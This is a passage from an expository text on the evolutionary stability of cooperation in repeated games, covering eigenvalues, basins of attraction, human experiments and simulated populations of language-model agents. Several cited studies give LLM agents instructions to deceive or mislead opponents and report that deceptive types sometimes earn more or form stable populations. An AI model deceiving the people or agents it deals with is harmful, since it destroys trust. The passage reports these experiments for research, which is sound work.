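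With win-stay, lose-shift as a fourth strategy, the cycles can become chaotic. This happened in simulations by You and colleagues of a game with a benefit of 1, a cost c, a mistake rate of 1% and a mutation rate of 0.0001. When c is above roughly 0.4, some populations keep cycling, mostly among ALLD, TFT and ALLC. As c falls from 0.475, the period of one such cycle doubles repeatedly, and at c = 0.453 the cycle is chaotic. Two populations that start with almost identical shares of each strategy then follow different paths.

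Yet universal win-stay, lose-shift passes the Jacobian test at both costs. At c = 0.46, a population may end up close to universal win-stay, lose-shift, close to universal defection, or in a cycle, depending on where it starts. The test correctly shows that the cooperative state is locally stable, but it cannot detect the chaos elsewhere.

Even a small mutation rate can change the dynamics of this model substantially. The values of c at which the main sequence of period doublings occurs scale roughly as μ^0.1, so making mutation a thousand times rarer only halves them. The displacement formula also fails at the mixture of ALLD, TFT and ALLC near the cycle. Win-stay, lose-shift earns exactly the average payoff there, so its eigenvalue is zero without mutation, and the predicted displacement does not vanish as μ approaches 0.

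### Trying each action a few times

All the rules so far respond to each strategy's average payoff in the population. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) analyses a rule based on personal experience instead. Members who reconsider their behaviour try each action k times, each time against a new random opponent, and adopt the action with the higher average payoff in those trials. A newcomer to a town may choose a route to work in a similar way, trying each one a few times and keeping the one that seemed fastest.

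In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is a strict equilibrium and is stable under every rule that meets Sandholm's condition. But suppose that learners try each strategy k = 2 times, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a small share ε of the population cooperates. Most learners meet only defectors and choose to defect. However, about 2ε of learners meet one cooperator in their two trials of cooperation and earn 3 + 0 = 3. Defecting twice against defectors earns 2, so these learners choose to cooperate. Their share is twice the existing share of cooperators, so cooperation spreads.

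The rule escapes Sandholm's theorem because cooperation grows even though it earns less on average. To state the condition, Arigapudi and colleagues rescale payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector then earns 1 + g and a lone cooperator −l. For k of at least 2, defection is unstable if

l < 1/(k − 1)

and stable if l is larger than that. If g is also below 1/(k − 1), almost every population settles at the same level of cooperation, between 28% and 50%. It is 28% for k = 2, 33% for k = 3 and 41% for k = 10.

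The usual payoffs give l = 1/2 and g = 1, so defection is unstable at k = 2 and stable at k = 4 and above. At k = 3, its stability depends on how learners break ties. At k = 2, the 28% minimum does not apply because it requires g < 1, and between 24% and 28% of the population cooperate, again depending on ties.

Arigapudi and colleagues compare their predictions with a review of 29 laboratory sessions, in which players cooperated 37% of the time on average. This is weak evidence for the model because the median value of l in those sessions was 1. At l = 1, the model predicts universal defection for k = 3, and k = 2 is exactly the borderline case. Concern for fairness or errors could also explain the cooperation, although Arigapudi and colleagues argue that these explanations fit less well with how cooperation varied across games.

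The same approach can be applied to GRIM and ALLD, with each trial being a whole repeated match and δ a weight on future payoffs. One encounter with a defector can now put a learner off cooperating. At k = 2 and δ = 0.7, a learner who tries GRIM against one GRIM player and one ALLD player earns 3 + 0.7 = 3.7, while trying ALLD twice against GRIM players earns 4.4. Defectors therefore spread. In general, Arigapudi and colleagues' criterion makes a GRIM population stable against ALLD when

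δ > (2k + 3)/(4k + 1).

| Trials of each strategy | Minimum δ for GRIM | All GRIM at δ = 0.7 | All ALLD at δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | unstable | unstable |
| 3 | 0.69 | stable | unstable |
| 7 | 0.59 | stable | unstable |
| 8 | 0.58 | stable | stable |

With more trials, luck matters less and the minimum δ falls towards the usual 1/2. Any strict equilibrium becomes stable once the number of trials, k, is large enough. With three to seven trials at δ = 0.7, universal GRIM is stable and universal defection is not, an advantage that cooperation lacks under the replicator equation.

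## How large a disturbance cooperation survives

The sign of the leading eigenvalue (the one with the largest real part) shows whether a population recovers from a small disturbance, and its size shows how fast. How large a disturbance cooperation can survive depends instead on the basin of attraction, the set of starting shares from which the population returns to cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a GRIM population passes the eigenvalue test against ALLD at both δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.55. But if half the population switches to ALLD, cooperation recovers at δ = 0.7 and collapses at δ = 0.55.

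### Recovery time and the tipping share

Near a stable fixed point with leading eigenvalue λ, a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its size in time 1/|λ|, called the recovery time. For GRIM against ALLD at δ = 0.7, the recovery time is 1/0.8 = 1.25 units of time. With several eigenvalues, the one closest to zero sets the recovery time, because disturbances in the other directions die out sooner.

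The linear estimate gets worse as the disturbance grows. If 10% of the GRIM population switches to ALLD, the defectors take 3.2 units of time to fall to 1%, close to the predicted 2.9. If 70% switch, they take 16 units instead of the predicted 5.3, because the population starts close to the unstable mixture and moves away from it slowly.

The share of GRIM in that mixture, x, is the tipping share, which a population has to exceed to recover. Compared with an ALLD player, a GRIM player gains R − T(1 − δ) − δP against each GRIM opponent and loses (1 − δ)(P − S) against each ALLD opponent. The two strategies earn the same when

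x = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [R − T(1 − δ) − δP + (1 − δ)(P − S)].

With the running payoffs this is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Eigenvalue of ALLD | Recovery time | Tipping share of GRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −0.04 | 25 | 92% |
| 0.55 | −0.2 | 5 | 69% |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.25 | 27% |
| 0.9 | −1.6 | 0.63 | 6% |

The formula combines the eigenvalues at the two ends. At δ = 0.7, the eigenvalue is −0.3 for a rare GRIM player among defectors and −0.8 for a rare ALLD player among GRIM players, so the tipping share is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8). Testing only the cooperative state gives just one of these two eigenvalues. Switching the table from payoffs per round to payoffs per match changes the eigenvalues but not the tipping share.

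In the table, recovery slows as the basin shrinks, but a smaller basin doesn't always mean slower recovery. At δ = 0.7, lowering S from 0 to −5 raises the tipping share from 27% to 69% but leaves the recovery time at 1.25.

TFT shows the opposite combination against alternators, who defect in every second round. At δ = 0.7 a TFT population recovers from alternators about 14 times more slowly than from ALLD. But it recovers from any number of them, because TFT earns more than they do whatever the shares of the two strategies. Against ALLD, TFT has the same tipping share as GRIM.

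### Basins with three or more strategies

With two strategies a single number separates the basins. With three, the boundary is a curve, and adding a strategy can move it even if no eigenvalue becomes positive. For GRIM, ALLC and ALLD at δ = 0.7, the separating path worked out earlier is a straight line in their shares g, c and d, and cooperation wins when

8g > 6c + 3d.

If all combinations of the three shares are equally likely, this holds for 42% of starting points. Without ALLC the figure was 73%.

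Disturbances that start from universal GRIM look less dangerous, because cooperation returns whenever newcomers replace less than 57% of the population, whatever their mixture of strategies. ALLC players are the most dangerous newcomers, since ALLD players alone would have to replace 73% of the population to stop cooperation from returning. The overall size of a basin therefore doesn't show how far the cooperative state is from its edge.

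A strategy's basin of attraction may be large against one set of rivals and tiny against another. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) examines which strategies keep a basin above some fixed size against any finite set of rivals when players are patient and mistakes are rare. Win-stay, lose-shift meets this standard under certain conditions, but GRIM does not.

With many strategies there is usually no formula for the boundary, so analysts draw starting points at random, simulate the population from each one and calculate the fraction that end at the cooperative state. The physicist Peter Menck and colleagues introduced this fraction as a measure of stability called basin stability, according to *Ambient Forcing* (2022), a paper on power grids. Perera and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 random starts in the electricity game. According to *Effortless estimation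 of basins of attraction* (2021), running each simulation for a long time and looking at where it ends may work well when the possible destinations are fixed points.

If s of L simulations return, the estimate is b = s/L, with a standard error of

√[b(1 − b)/L].

If the basin covers 42% of the possible starting points and 1,000 are simulated, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, regardless of the number of strategies. If every simulation returns to the cooperative equilibrium, the formula gives an error of zero, which is too low. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) corrects for this by adding one trial that counts as half a success and half a failure.

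Rounding errors can send individual simulated paths to the wrong destination without making the estimated share of starting points that reach each destination unreliable. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) found this for basins with fractal boundaries, where even a tiny error can change where a path ends up.

The way the starting points are drawn has a larger effect. Drawing an exponential random number for each strategy and dividing by the total makes all combinations equally likely. Drawing uniform random numbers instead puts too many points in the middle. For GRIM and ALLD at δ = 0.7, this gives universal defection a basin of 19% instead of 27%.

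Even a correct estimate of the share of states from which cooperation recovers equals the probability of recovery only if a disturbance is equally likely to leave the population in any state. For an established cooperative population, a more informative test is to replace, say, 20% of the members with random newcomers and count how often cooperation returns.

### When players can start again

Russell and colleagues analysed basins in their game with restarts, where each player follows a list of m moves. The only punishment for a mismatch is starting the list again, so the start of the list has to be unpleasant. Every stable cooperative list opens with a phase in which both players defect, which Russell and colleagues call the hazing period.

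Suppose the residents defect for h rounds and then cooperate. A player who defects in the next round gains T − R, and the pair starts again. For h rounds the player then earns P instead of R, after which both are back where they were. Defecting does not pay if

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δʰ) > T − R.

With the running payoffs, the sum of the powers of δ has to exceed 1. One opening defection is never enough. A cooperative three-move list can contain at most two, which require δ above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. Three require δ above about 0.54, and four require about 0.52. As the opening gets longer, the threshold approaches 1/2, the same as for GRIM, because returning to an endless phase of defection is GRIM's punishment.

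When δ is close to 1, a stable cooperative list must open with more than (T − R)/(R − P) defections, which means at least two with the running payoffs, and end with cooperation. The moves in between can be anything, so when m is at least 3 there are 2ᵐ⁻³ stable cooperative lists, plus permanent defection. Lists of seven moves have 17 stable states and lists of ten moves have 129, each with its own basin.

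The basin of permanent defection has an upper limit that is easy to calculate. Compare permanent defection with the list that defects until its last move and only then cooperates. Any other list cooperates earlier, so the pair starts again before these two lists differ, and both earn the same from it. Their relative growth therefore depends only on their own shares. Permanent defection loses ground to the late cooperators when its share is less than φ times theirs, where, for S = 0,

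φ = [(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵐ⁻¹) − (T − R)] / P.

Once this condition holds, it continues to hold, so the population cannot end in universal defection. If all starting points are equally likely, the condition fails at the start with probability 1/(1 + φ), so the basin of defection contains at most that fraction of the starting points.

| Length of list | Limit at δ = 0.7 | Limit at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
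| 3 moves | 72% | 41% |
| 7 moves | 32% | 13% |
| endless | 27% | 6% |

For three-move lists with these payoffs, the limit is exactly the size of the basin. For endless lists, it equals GRIM's tipping share. As δ also approaches 1, the limit falls to zero, so almost every starting point leads away from universal defection.

A population that escapes universal defection may not reach the best outcome. The most efficient stable list defects twice and then cooperates forever. Russell and colleagues simulated seven-move lists from 100,000 starting points and found that the largest basins belong to lists with longer openings. The basin of the most efficient list shrinks as lists get longer.

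A comparison of two lists at δ = 0.99 shows why. Players who open with two defections earn 2.96 per round among themselves, and players who open with three earn 2.94. When the two types meet, they both defect for two rounds, and in the third the player with the longer opening earns 5 and the other earns 0. The pair then repeats this sequence. The shorter, more efficient list prevails only if it starts with more than 78% of the population, even though the population gains just 0.02 per round from it. With longer lists, more rivals can also exploit it in this way.

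Restarts can also happen by accident. Russell and colleagues let a pair start again with probability ε after a round in which the moves agreed. δ(1 − ε) then replaces δ in the conditions above. At δ = 0.9, three-move lists can sustain cooperation if fewer than 31% of such rounds end in an accidental restart, and very long lists if fewer than 44% do. Cooperation can therefore survive more accidents when openings are longer, though longer openings make efficient cooperation harder to reach. If ε is at least (R − P)/(T − P), which is one half here, no cooperative list is stable at any δ.

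Accidents also keep the upper limit on defection's basin above zero. With very long lists and δ close to 1, the limit stays at 2.7% if ε is 5% and at 14% if ε is 20%, so Russell and colleagues cannot guarantee that defection disappears in this case. They also caution that chance events in a finite population could change the sizes of the basins.

### Do people cooperate where the basin is large?

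The tipping share also matters to someone deciding how to play a repeated game. If the other player will use either GRIM or ALLD, GRIM is the better choice only when the probability of meeting GRIM is above the tipping share. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) accordingly defines the basin of ALLD as the range of beliefs about the other player for which ALLD is the better choice. Experimenters can therefore test whether basins predict behaviour by changing the payoffs and δ.

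Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran such a test with 266 students at New York University. After each round, the game continued with probability 1/2 or 3/4. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 points, and R was 32, 40 or 48. The two probabilities and three values of R made six versions of the game, and each session of 12 to 20 students played only one. Students were randomly paired again after every game and played between 23 and 77 games, so they had time to learn. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round of a game.

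| δ | R | Tipping share | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | none, GRIM is unstable | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

If the students behaved like a population under the replicator equation, cooperation would rise when its initial level was above the tipping share and fall when it was below. This happened in five of the six versions. The exception is δ = 1/2 with R = 48, where 57% cooperated at first, above the tipping share of 38%, but the average over all games was 39%.

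The distance between δ and its minimum for GRIM ranks the versions by cooperation less well than the tipping share does. That distance is 0.42 for δ = 1/2 with R = 48 and 0.35 for δ = 3/4 with R = 40, but students cooperated far more in the second version, which has the smaller tipping share. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that ALLD and TFT accounted for 80% of the data late in the sessions. TFT has the same tipping share against ALLD as GRIM, so the tipping shares calculated for GRIM also apply to TFT.

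The payoffs and δ did not fully determine behaviour. In the three versions with a tipping share below one half, cooperation rose between the first and last game in six sessions and fell in three. Students were more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had and, in most versions, if their previous game had been long. Early luck can therefore push a group towards or away from cooperation.

Five years later, the same economists pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016). In the seventh game, 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round when the tipping share was below one half, and 16% otherwise. Among combinations with a tipping share below one half, cooperation was higher when the share was smaller.

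The pooled data also show that S matters, although the minimum δ for GRIM does not depend on it. In one experiment, δ was 3/4 and the minimum was only 1/2, but cooperating with a defector instead of defecting lowered a player's payoff by eight times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The tipping share was 80%, and cooperation was very low.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, extended the data to 161 sessions of repeated games. Average cooperation was 10.5% where δ was below the minimum for GRIM, 18.6% where δ was above that minimum but the tipping share was more than one half, and 53.6% where the tipping share was less than one half. Cooperation was thus only about eight percentage points higher where it passed the eigenvalue test but had a tipping share above one half than where it failed the test.

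Their preferred index is the distance between δ and the value at which the tipping share is one half, and it predicted cooperation slightly better than the tipping share did. When this distance is moderate, sessions of the same game can end very differently. In simulations of their learning model, 90% of such sessions had cooperation rates between 0% and 79% even after 10,000 games. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the size of ALLD's basin also helps explain how much people cooperate at the start of games with a known last round, where backward induction predicts no cooperation.

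### Learning programs

Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked the same question about pairs of Q-learning programs that remember the last round. The simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ, learning rate and exploration rate (how often a program makes a random move), with 100 pairs playing a million rounds for each combination. Schaefer counted a pair as cooperative if its final strategies would leave mutual defection after entering it and neither program was exploited more than half the time. This excludes pairs of GRIM players, which never leave mutual defection.

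Schaefer's index also reflects the strength of the pull towards each state. The shares of GRIM and ALLD move like a ball on a landscape with a hilltop at the tipping share and a valley at each pure state. The tipping share gives the widths of the valleys, and Schaefer's index compares their depths. At δ = 0.7 with the running payoffs, GRIM's valley is 2.7 times as wide as ALLD's and 14 times as deep.

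In the simulations, cooperative pairs began to appear when the ratio of depths reached about δ/(1 − δ), multiplied by a correction for the programs' settings. The correction varies widely with those settings, so whether two programs learn to cooperate depends on how they learn as well as on the game. Schaefer estimates the correction at about 0.3 when the learning and exploration rates are both 1%, and at about 143 when both are 10%. At δ = 0.9, the cooperative valley must therefore be about 3 times as deep in the first case and about 1,300 times as deep in the second.

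The boundary was sharp only when δ and R were well above what GRIM needs. Near those minimum values, some programs with low learning rates cooperated where the index predicted defection. Schaefer presents the relationship as an empirical regularity and leaves explaining it theoretically to future work.

Schaefer then compared the programs with the human subjects in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data. Across the 24 combinations of payoffs and δ where GRIM can sustain cooperation, the correlation between the programs' and the subjects' cooperation rates was above 0.8 once the subjects had some experience. The evidence that depth predicts human behaviour better than width is weak, because the two indices gave different predictions for only one combination. In that combination, the tipping share was about 35%, which favours cooperation, but the ratio of depths was too low to favour it, and fewer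 than half of the subjects cooperated.

### Populations small enough for luck to matter

Under the replicator equation, a population below the tipping share never crosses it, but a finite population can cross it by chance. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues calculated the probability that a single newcomer's strategy takes over a population of N members. At each step, one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member. A strategy that has no effect on fitness takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours the takeover if the probability is higher than 1/N.

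Their result is the one-third rule. It applies when each of two strategies is the best reply to itself, the population is large and the game has only a small effect on fitness. Selection then favours a strategy taking over if its tipping share is below one third, meaning that it earns more than the resident strategy when a third of the population uses it. With the running payoffs, GRIM or TFT meets this condition against ALLD when δ is above 2/3, which means more than three rounds per match on average.

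Cooperation needs longer matches in small populations, because helping an opponent means helping one of only a few competitors. TFT needs matches averaging more than 6.75 rounds in a population of four and more than 10.5 in a population of three. At δ = 0.7 the population must have at least 25 members. Very large populations are also unfavourable if the strength of selection stays fixed, because a single cooperator is then very unlikely to reach the tipping share. Nowak and colleagues conclude that intermediate sizes are best for starting cooperation. Even so, in a population of 100 a favoured newcomer may take over only slightly more than once in a hundred attempts.

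The rule also implies that a single defector threatens a cooperative population when ALLD's tipping share is below one third. ALLD's tipping share is one minus GRIM's, so this happens when GRIM's is above two thirds.

| δ | Tipping share of GRIM | In a large population with weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 5/9 | above 2/3 | selection favours ALLD replacing GRIM |
| 5/9 to 2/3 | between 1/3 and 2/3 | selection favours neither replacement |
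| above 2/3 | below 1/3 | selection favours GRIM replacing ALLD |

At δ = 0.55, a GRIM population passes the Jacobian test, but a single defector takes it over more often than a newcomer with the same fitness as everyone else would.

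## Testing stability when payoffs are measured

The payoff tables so far came from formulas, because every strategy was a known rule. With people or AI agents the rule is usually unknown, but an experimenter can let each pair of types play several games and enter their average payoffs in the table. Each eigenvalue at a pure state is still an invader's payoff minus the residents' payoff, but it is now an estimate, and if it is close to zero, a few unusual games can change its sign.

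### One language model with three instructions

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested populations of AI agents in this way. All the agents were copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small language model from Google, and only their instructions differed. Neutral agents tried to maximise their payoff. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and were allowed to mislead the opponent. Benevolent agents were told to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own, but to defend themselves against exploitation.

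The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for 30 rounds. Each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite by accident. In one condition the agents could send each other a one-sentence message every round, and in the other they could not. The three types form six pairings, counting each type against itself, and each pairing played 15 games per condition. Tirapongprasert and colleagues print one table of average payoffs per round, without a label for the condition:

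| | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Subtracting the diagonal entry from the other entries in each column gives the eigenvalues:

| Everyone is | Neutral invades at | Deceptive invades at | Benevolent invades at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | −0.64 | +0.01 | unstable |
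| Deceptive | +0.10 | – | +0.23 | unstable |
| Benevolent | −0.06 | −0.27 | – | stable |

Benevolent agents earn the most in every column, so under the replicator equation they take over from any starting point that includes some of them.

A benevolent population is not very cooperative, though. Two players average 3 in a round when both cooperate, 2.5 when one does and 1 when neither does, so an average of 1.90 means that between 30% and 45% of the moves were cooperative. Neutral agents average 2.33 among themselves, which puts the range at 44% to 67%. The neutral and benevolent types are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 2.34, 2.33, 1.90 and 1.84, in which the benevolent type is the defector. If the +0.01 is real, benevolent agents displace neutral ones and everyone earns less.

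### Resampling the games

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used resampling to see how much the results depended on chance. For each pairing, they drew games at random, with replacement, from those played. They averaged the payoffs into a new table, found its fixed points and classified each by its eigenvalues in the tangent space. They did this 2,000 times for each condition.

Without messages, the neutral population was stable in 86% of the resampled tables, the deceptive one in 26% and the benevolent one in 21%. These shares add up to 133%, so some tables had more than one stable population. With messages, the benevolent population was stable in 70% of the tables and deceptive agents died out. A saddle with all three types present appeared in 4.6% of the tables without messages and in only one of the 2,000 with them.

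These percentages also show which condition the printed table describes. Resampled tables scatter around the original, so an eigenvalue that is clearly negative in the original should be negative in most of them. In the printed table the benevolent population is stable and the neutral one is not, which is hard to reconcile with 21% and 86% but fits the condition with messages.

A negative eigenvalue in 70% of the resampled tables is weak evidence that the benevolent population is stable. If the eigenvalue were truly zero, the share of tables in which it came out negative would be roughly equally likely to take any value from 0% to 100%, so a share of 70% or more would occur in about three experiments out of ten. In the other 30% of the tables, neutral agents persist, alone or mixed with benevolent ones, because the deceptive agents have disappeared.

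The percentage also gives a rough idea of the sampling error. Deceptive agents, at −0.27, are unlikely to have caused many of the failures, so most must come from neutral agents, at −0.06. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a value of −0.06 that comes out negative 70% of the time has a standard error of about 0.11. With the same error, the +0.01 in a neutral population would come out negative almost half the time, so its sign is effectively unknown. The printed payoffs also have only two decimals, so the original estimate could be anywhere between 0 and 0.02.

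### How many games are enough

If s² is the variance of an average payoff from one game to the next, and each pairing plays n games, the standard error of an eigenvalue is

√[(s²ⱼᵢ + s²ᵢᵢ)/n],

where the first variance belongs to the invader's games against residents and the second to the residents' games among themselves. Halving the error takes four times as many games. Raising the 70% to 95% would take about ten times as many, or 150 games per pairing, if the averages stayed the same. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) proves a guarantee of the same form for a related method of ranking agents, in which the number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the payoff gap.

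Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, measured this kind of noise. They matched ten language models in five one-round games and ran each matchup 300 times. The share of payoff differences between models that they could detect levelled off at about 150 runs. Getting the sign of 95% of the differences right, judged against the full 300 runs, took 20 runs in the game that separated the models best and 200 in the game that separated them worst. Fifteen games per pairing can therefore settle the sign of a large eigenvalue such as −0.64, but not the sign of one such as −0.06.

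Sample size should be counted in games. One defection in round 6 can affect the next 24 rounds, so 15 games of 30 rounds contain much less information than 450 independent rounds would. For the same reason, resampling has to draw whole games, with both players' payoffs kept together. Extra games between residents are especially useful because the average payoff from these games enters every eigenvalue for that population, so a few games with unusually high payoffs make all the invaders look weaker.

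Resampling payoffs in this way is well established. According to *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games estimated from data, researchers proposed it in 2014. But it measures only random variation among games of the same kind, so it cannot show what would happen with a different prompt, game length or set of opponents.

### Do the averages match the discount factor?

Tirapongprasert and colleagues told the agents before every move that the game had a 70% chance of continuing for at least one more round. Games with that rule last 3.3 rounds on average, and only about one in 31,000 reaches a thirtieth round. But every game lasted 30 rounds, and the payoff table weights all rounds equally. This gives the first five rounds 17% of the weight, when they should have 83% with δ = 0.7.

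Averaging payoffs equally over rounds instead of discounting them can change the eigenvalues a lot. Against GRIM, ALLD earns 2.2 per round at δ = 0.7 but only 1.13 in a plain average over 30 rounds, so its eigenvalue goes from −0.8 to −1.87. Equal weights understate the early gain from defecting, but they can also make cooperation look worse. In one game without messages, two neutral agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to see how the other would react. By round 20 they were in mutual defection, which lasted until the end. Discounting would give little weight to most of that decline and raise the neutral agents' payoff against each other.

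Anyone with the round-by-round records can recompute the table with weights of 0.3 × 0.7ᵗ⁻¹ for round t, without playing more games. The new averages would probably be noisier, since the first round alone would have 30% of the weight. Ending the games at random with the stated probability would still be better, as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) did for chances of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a similar mismatch in an earlier version, which described a random ending although every game lasted 15 rounds and the prompt contained no information about when the game would end.

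A table measured at one δ is also a poor guide to payoffs at another. GRIM and ALLD follow the same rules at every δ, so δ changes only the weights of the rounds, but language models may change their rules. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), raising the chance that the game would end after each round from 10% to 25% made Google's Gemini models less forgiving and OpenAI's models more forgiving. At 75%, Gemini always defected. Measuring a table at δ = 0.9 and reweighting it for δ = 0.25 would therefore give the wrong eigenvalues for both companies' models. Finding a minimum discount factor by experiment requires new games at each value of δ.

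The size of the payoffs can matter too, even though multiplying them all by the same number changes only the speed of the replicator equation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh et al., 2026), five language models played 10,000 ten-round games with the same payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff in the prompt was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. An eigenvalue measured with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may therefore have a different sign when the same agents play for 500, 300, 100 and 0.

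### Who else might invade

The benevolent population resisted two invaders, both copies of the same small model. A different model, or the same one with slightly different wording, could do better. So could agents that differ from the residents only in how they respond to a defection, as ALLC differs from GRIM. Testing another invader requires only its games against the residents.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) shows that the result can depend on which candidates are included. In its game, six players contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds, and if the fund misses its target, they may all lose what they have kept. Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs of five language models in mixed groups and simulated a population in which agents copied those with higher payoffs. The winning model stayed the same when they resampled the games, so sampling error was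 small, but it sometimes changed when they removed one of the other models.

Invaders can also do better in a game tested by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, in which groups of four agents could either harvest apples or clean up the pollution that stops apples from growing. When the agents could send messages, a single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 apples per round, while each of the others earned 1.38. The eigenvalue compares the invader's payoff with that of residents in groups without an invader, because nearly all residents are in such groups when invaders are rare. Four benevolent agents would have to produce 28.5 apples per round to earn as much each as the invader, and no mixed group produced more than 11.5, so the benevolent population would almost certainly fail the test. Its members cannot punish one cheat by withholding cooperation, because everybody benefits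 from cleaning.

### Would anyone copy the winners?

For AI agents, imitation means that the people who deploy the agents notice the payoffs and switch, and price also matters to that choice. Mammadli and colleagues scored models on payoff and running cost, weighted equally. Larger models tended to earn slightly higher payoffs (correlation 0.37) but lower combined scores (correlation −0.54).

Costs are easy to add to the test. If a resident costs k more per round than an invader, in the same units as the payoffs, the invader's eigenvalue rises by k. A cost difference of 0.06 would cancel the advantage of benevolent agents over neutral ones in the printed table.

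Deployers may also lack the information that imitation requires. In Mammadli and colleagues' setting, deployers do not know which model the opponent uses, what payoff the opponent gets, or what payoff they would have got with a different model. Algorithms for learning the best model from experience did worse than using the best model throughout. If deployers copy slowly or with errors, a clearly nonzero eigenvalue may still show whether an invader spreads, but not how fast.

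The number of competing agents also matters. In Huynh and colleagues' simulations, a population of six, who all played in one group, favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least. Within a single group, a player who contributes less always earns more than the others, even if the whole group does worse. The replicator equation would miss this result because it assumes an infinite population. When the risk of losing everything was moderate or high, populations of just seven or eight favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share.

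### Stability tests and simulated paths in other studies

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 simulated populations in which types of language-model agents competed. Most followed the population from one or more starting points and did not calculate eigenvalues.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had copies of the model Kimi-K2 read the opponent's previous program and then write their own to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As in the Gemma experiment, some agents were told to maximise payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the payoffs over ten runs, drew the replicator flow, and identified two stable populations from the diagram, one honest and one deceptive. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. A flow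 diagram shows the signs of large eigenvalues, but not whether a weak flow would reverse in another ten runs.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics for six language models, starting from equal shares. When players met the same partner repeatedly, with δ = 0.8, selection raised the average payoff across four games from 59% to 99%, where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. The result covers only that starting point. Each combination of models played only three times, so they rely on results averaged over many combinations. Cooperation hardly changed when they told the models that δ was 0.7 or 0.9, so these models did not respond to δ as the theory predicts.

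*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports simulated paths for eight programs that can read each other's code. Every path from a random starting point ended in full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. In most populations, three programs survived together: CooperateBot (which always cooperates), TitForTatBot, and DupocBot (which defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate). The three earn the same from each other whatever their shares, so their mixtures form a set of fixed points with zero eigenvalues, like the line between GRIM and ALLC. The simulations do not show whether cooperation would last if the population drifted towards CooperateBot after reaching this set.

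*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) uses a different method. Four language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies as computer code, which then played matches of 1,000 rounds. Like Nowak and colleagues, Zúñiga Bolívar studied a finite population, here of 12 agents, and counted which type took over in 500 simulated runs. The study does not report eigenvalues, but some can be calculated from its payoffs. When moves are free of errors, the eigenvalue of the aggressive type in a cooperative population lies between −1.92 and −0.18 across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, so aggressive strategies could not invade in any of them.

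Neutral strategies are harder to keep out, since they often cooperate with cooperative ones in nearly every round and earn about the same. This fits the simulations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, where the cooperative and neutral types each took over in 49% of runs and the aggressive type in 2%. When each move had a 10% chance of going wrong and eight of the 12 starting agents were aggressive, the aggressive type took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Chance alone would have given it 67%, so selection barely worked against it.
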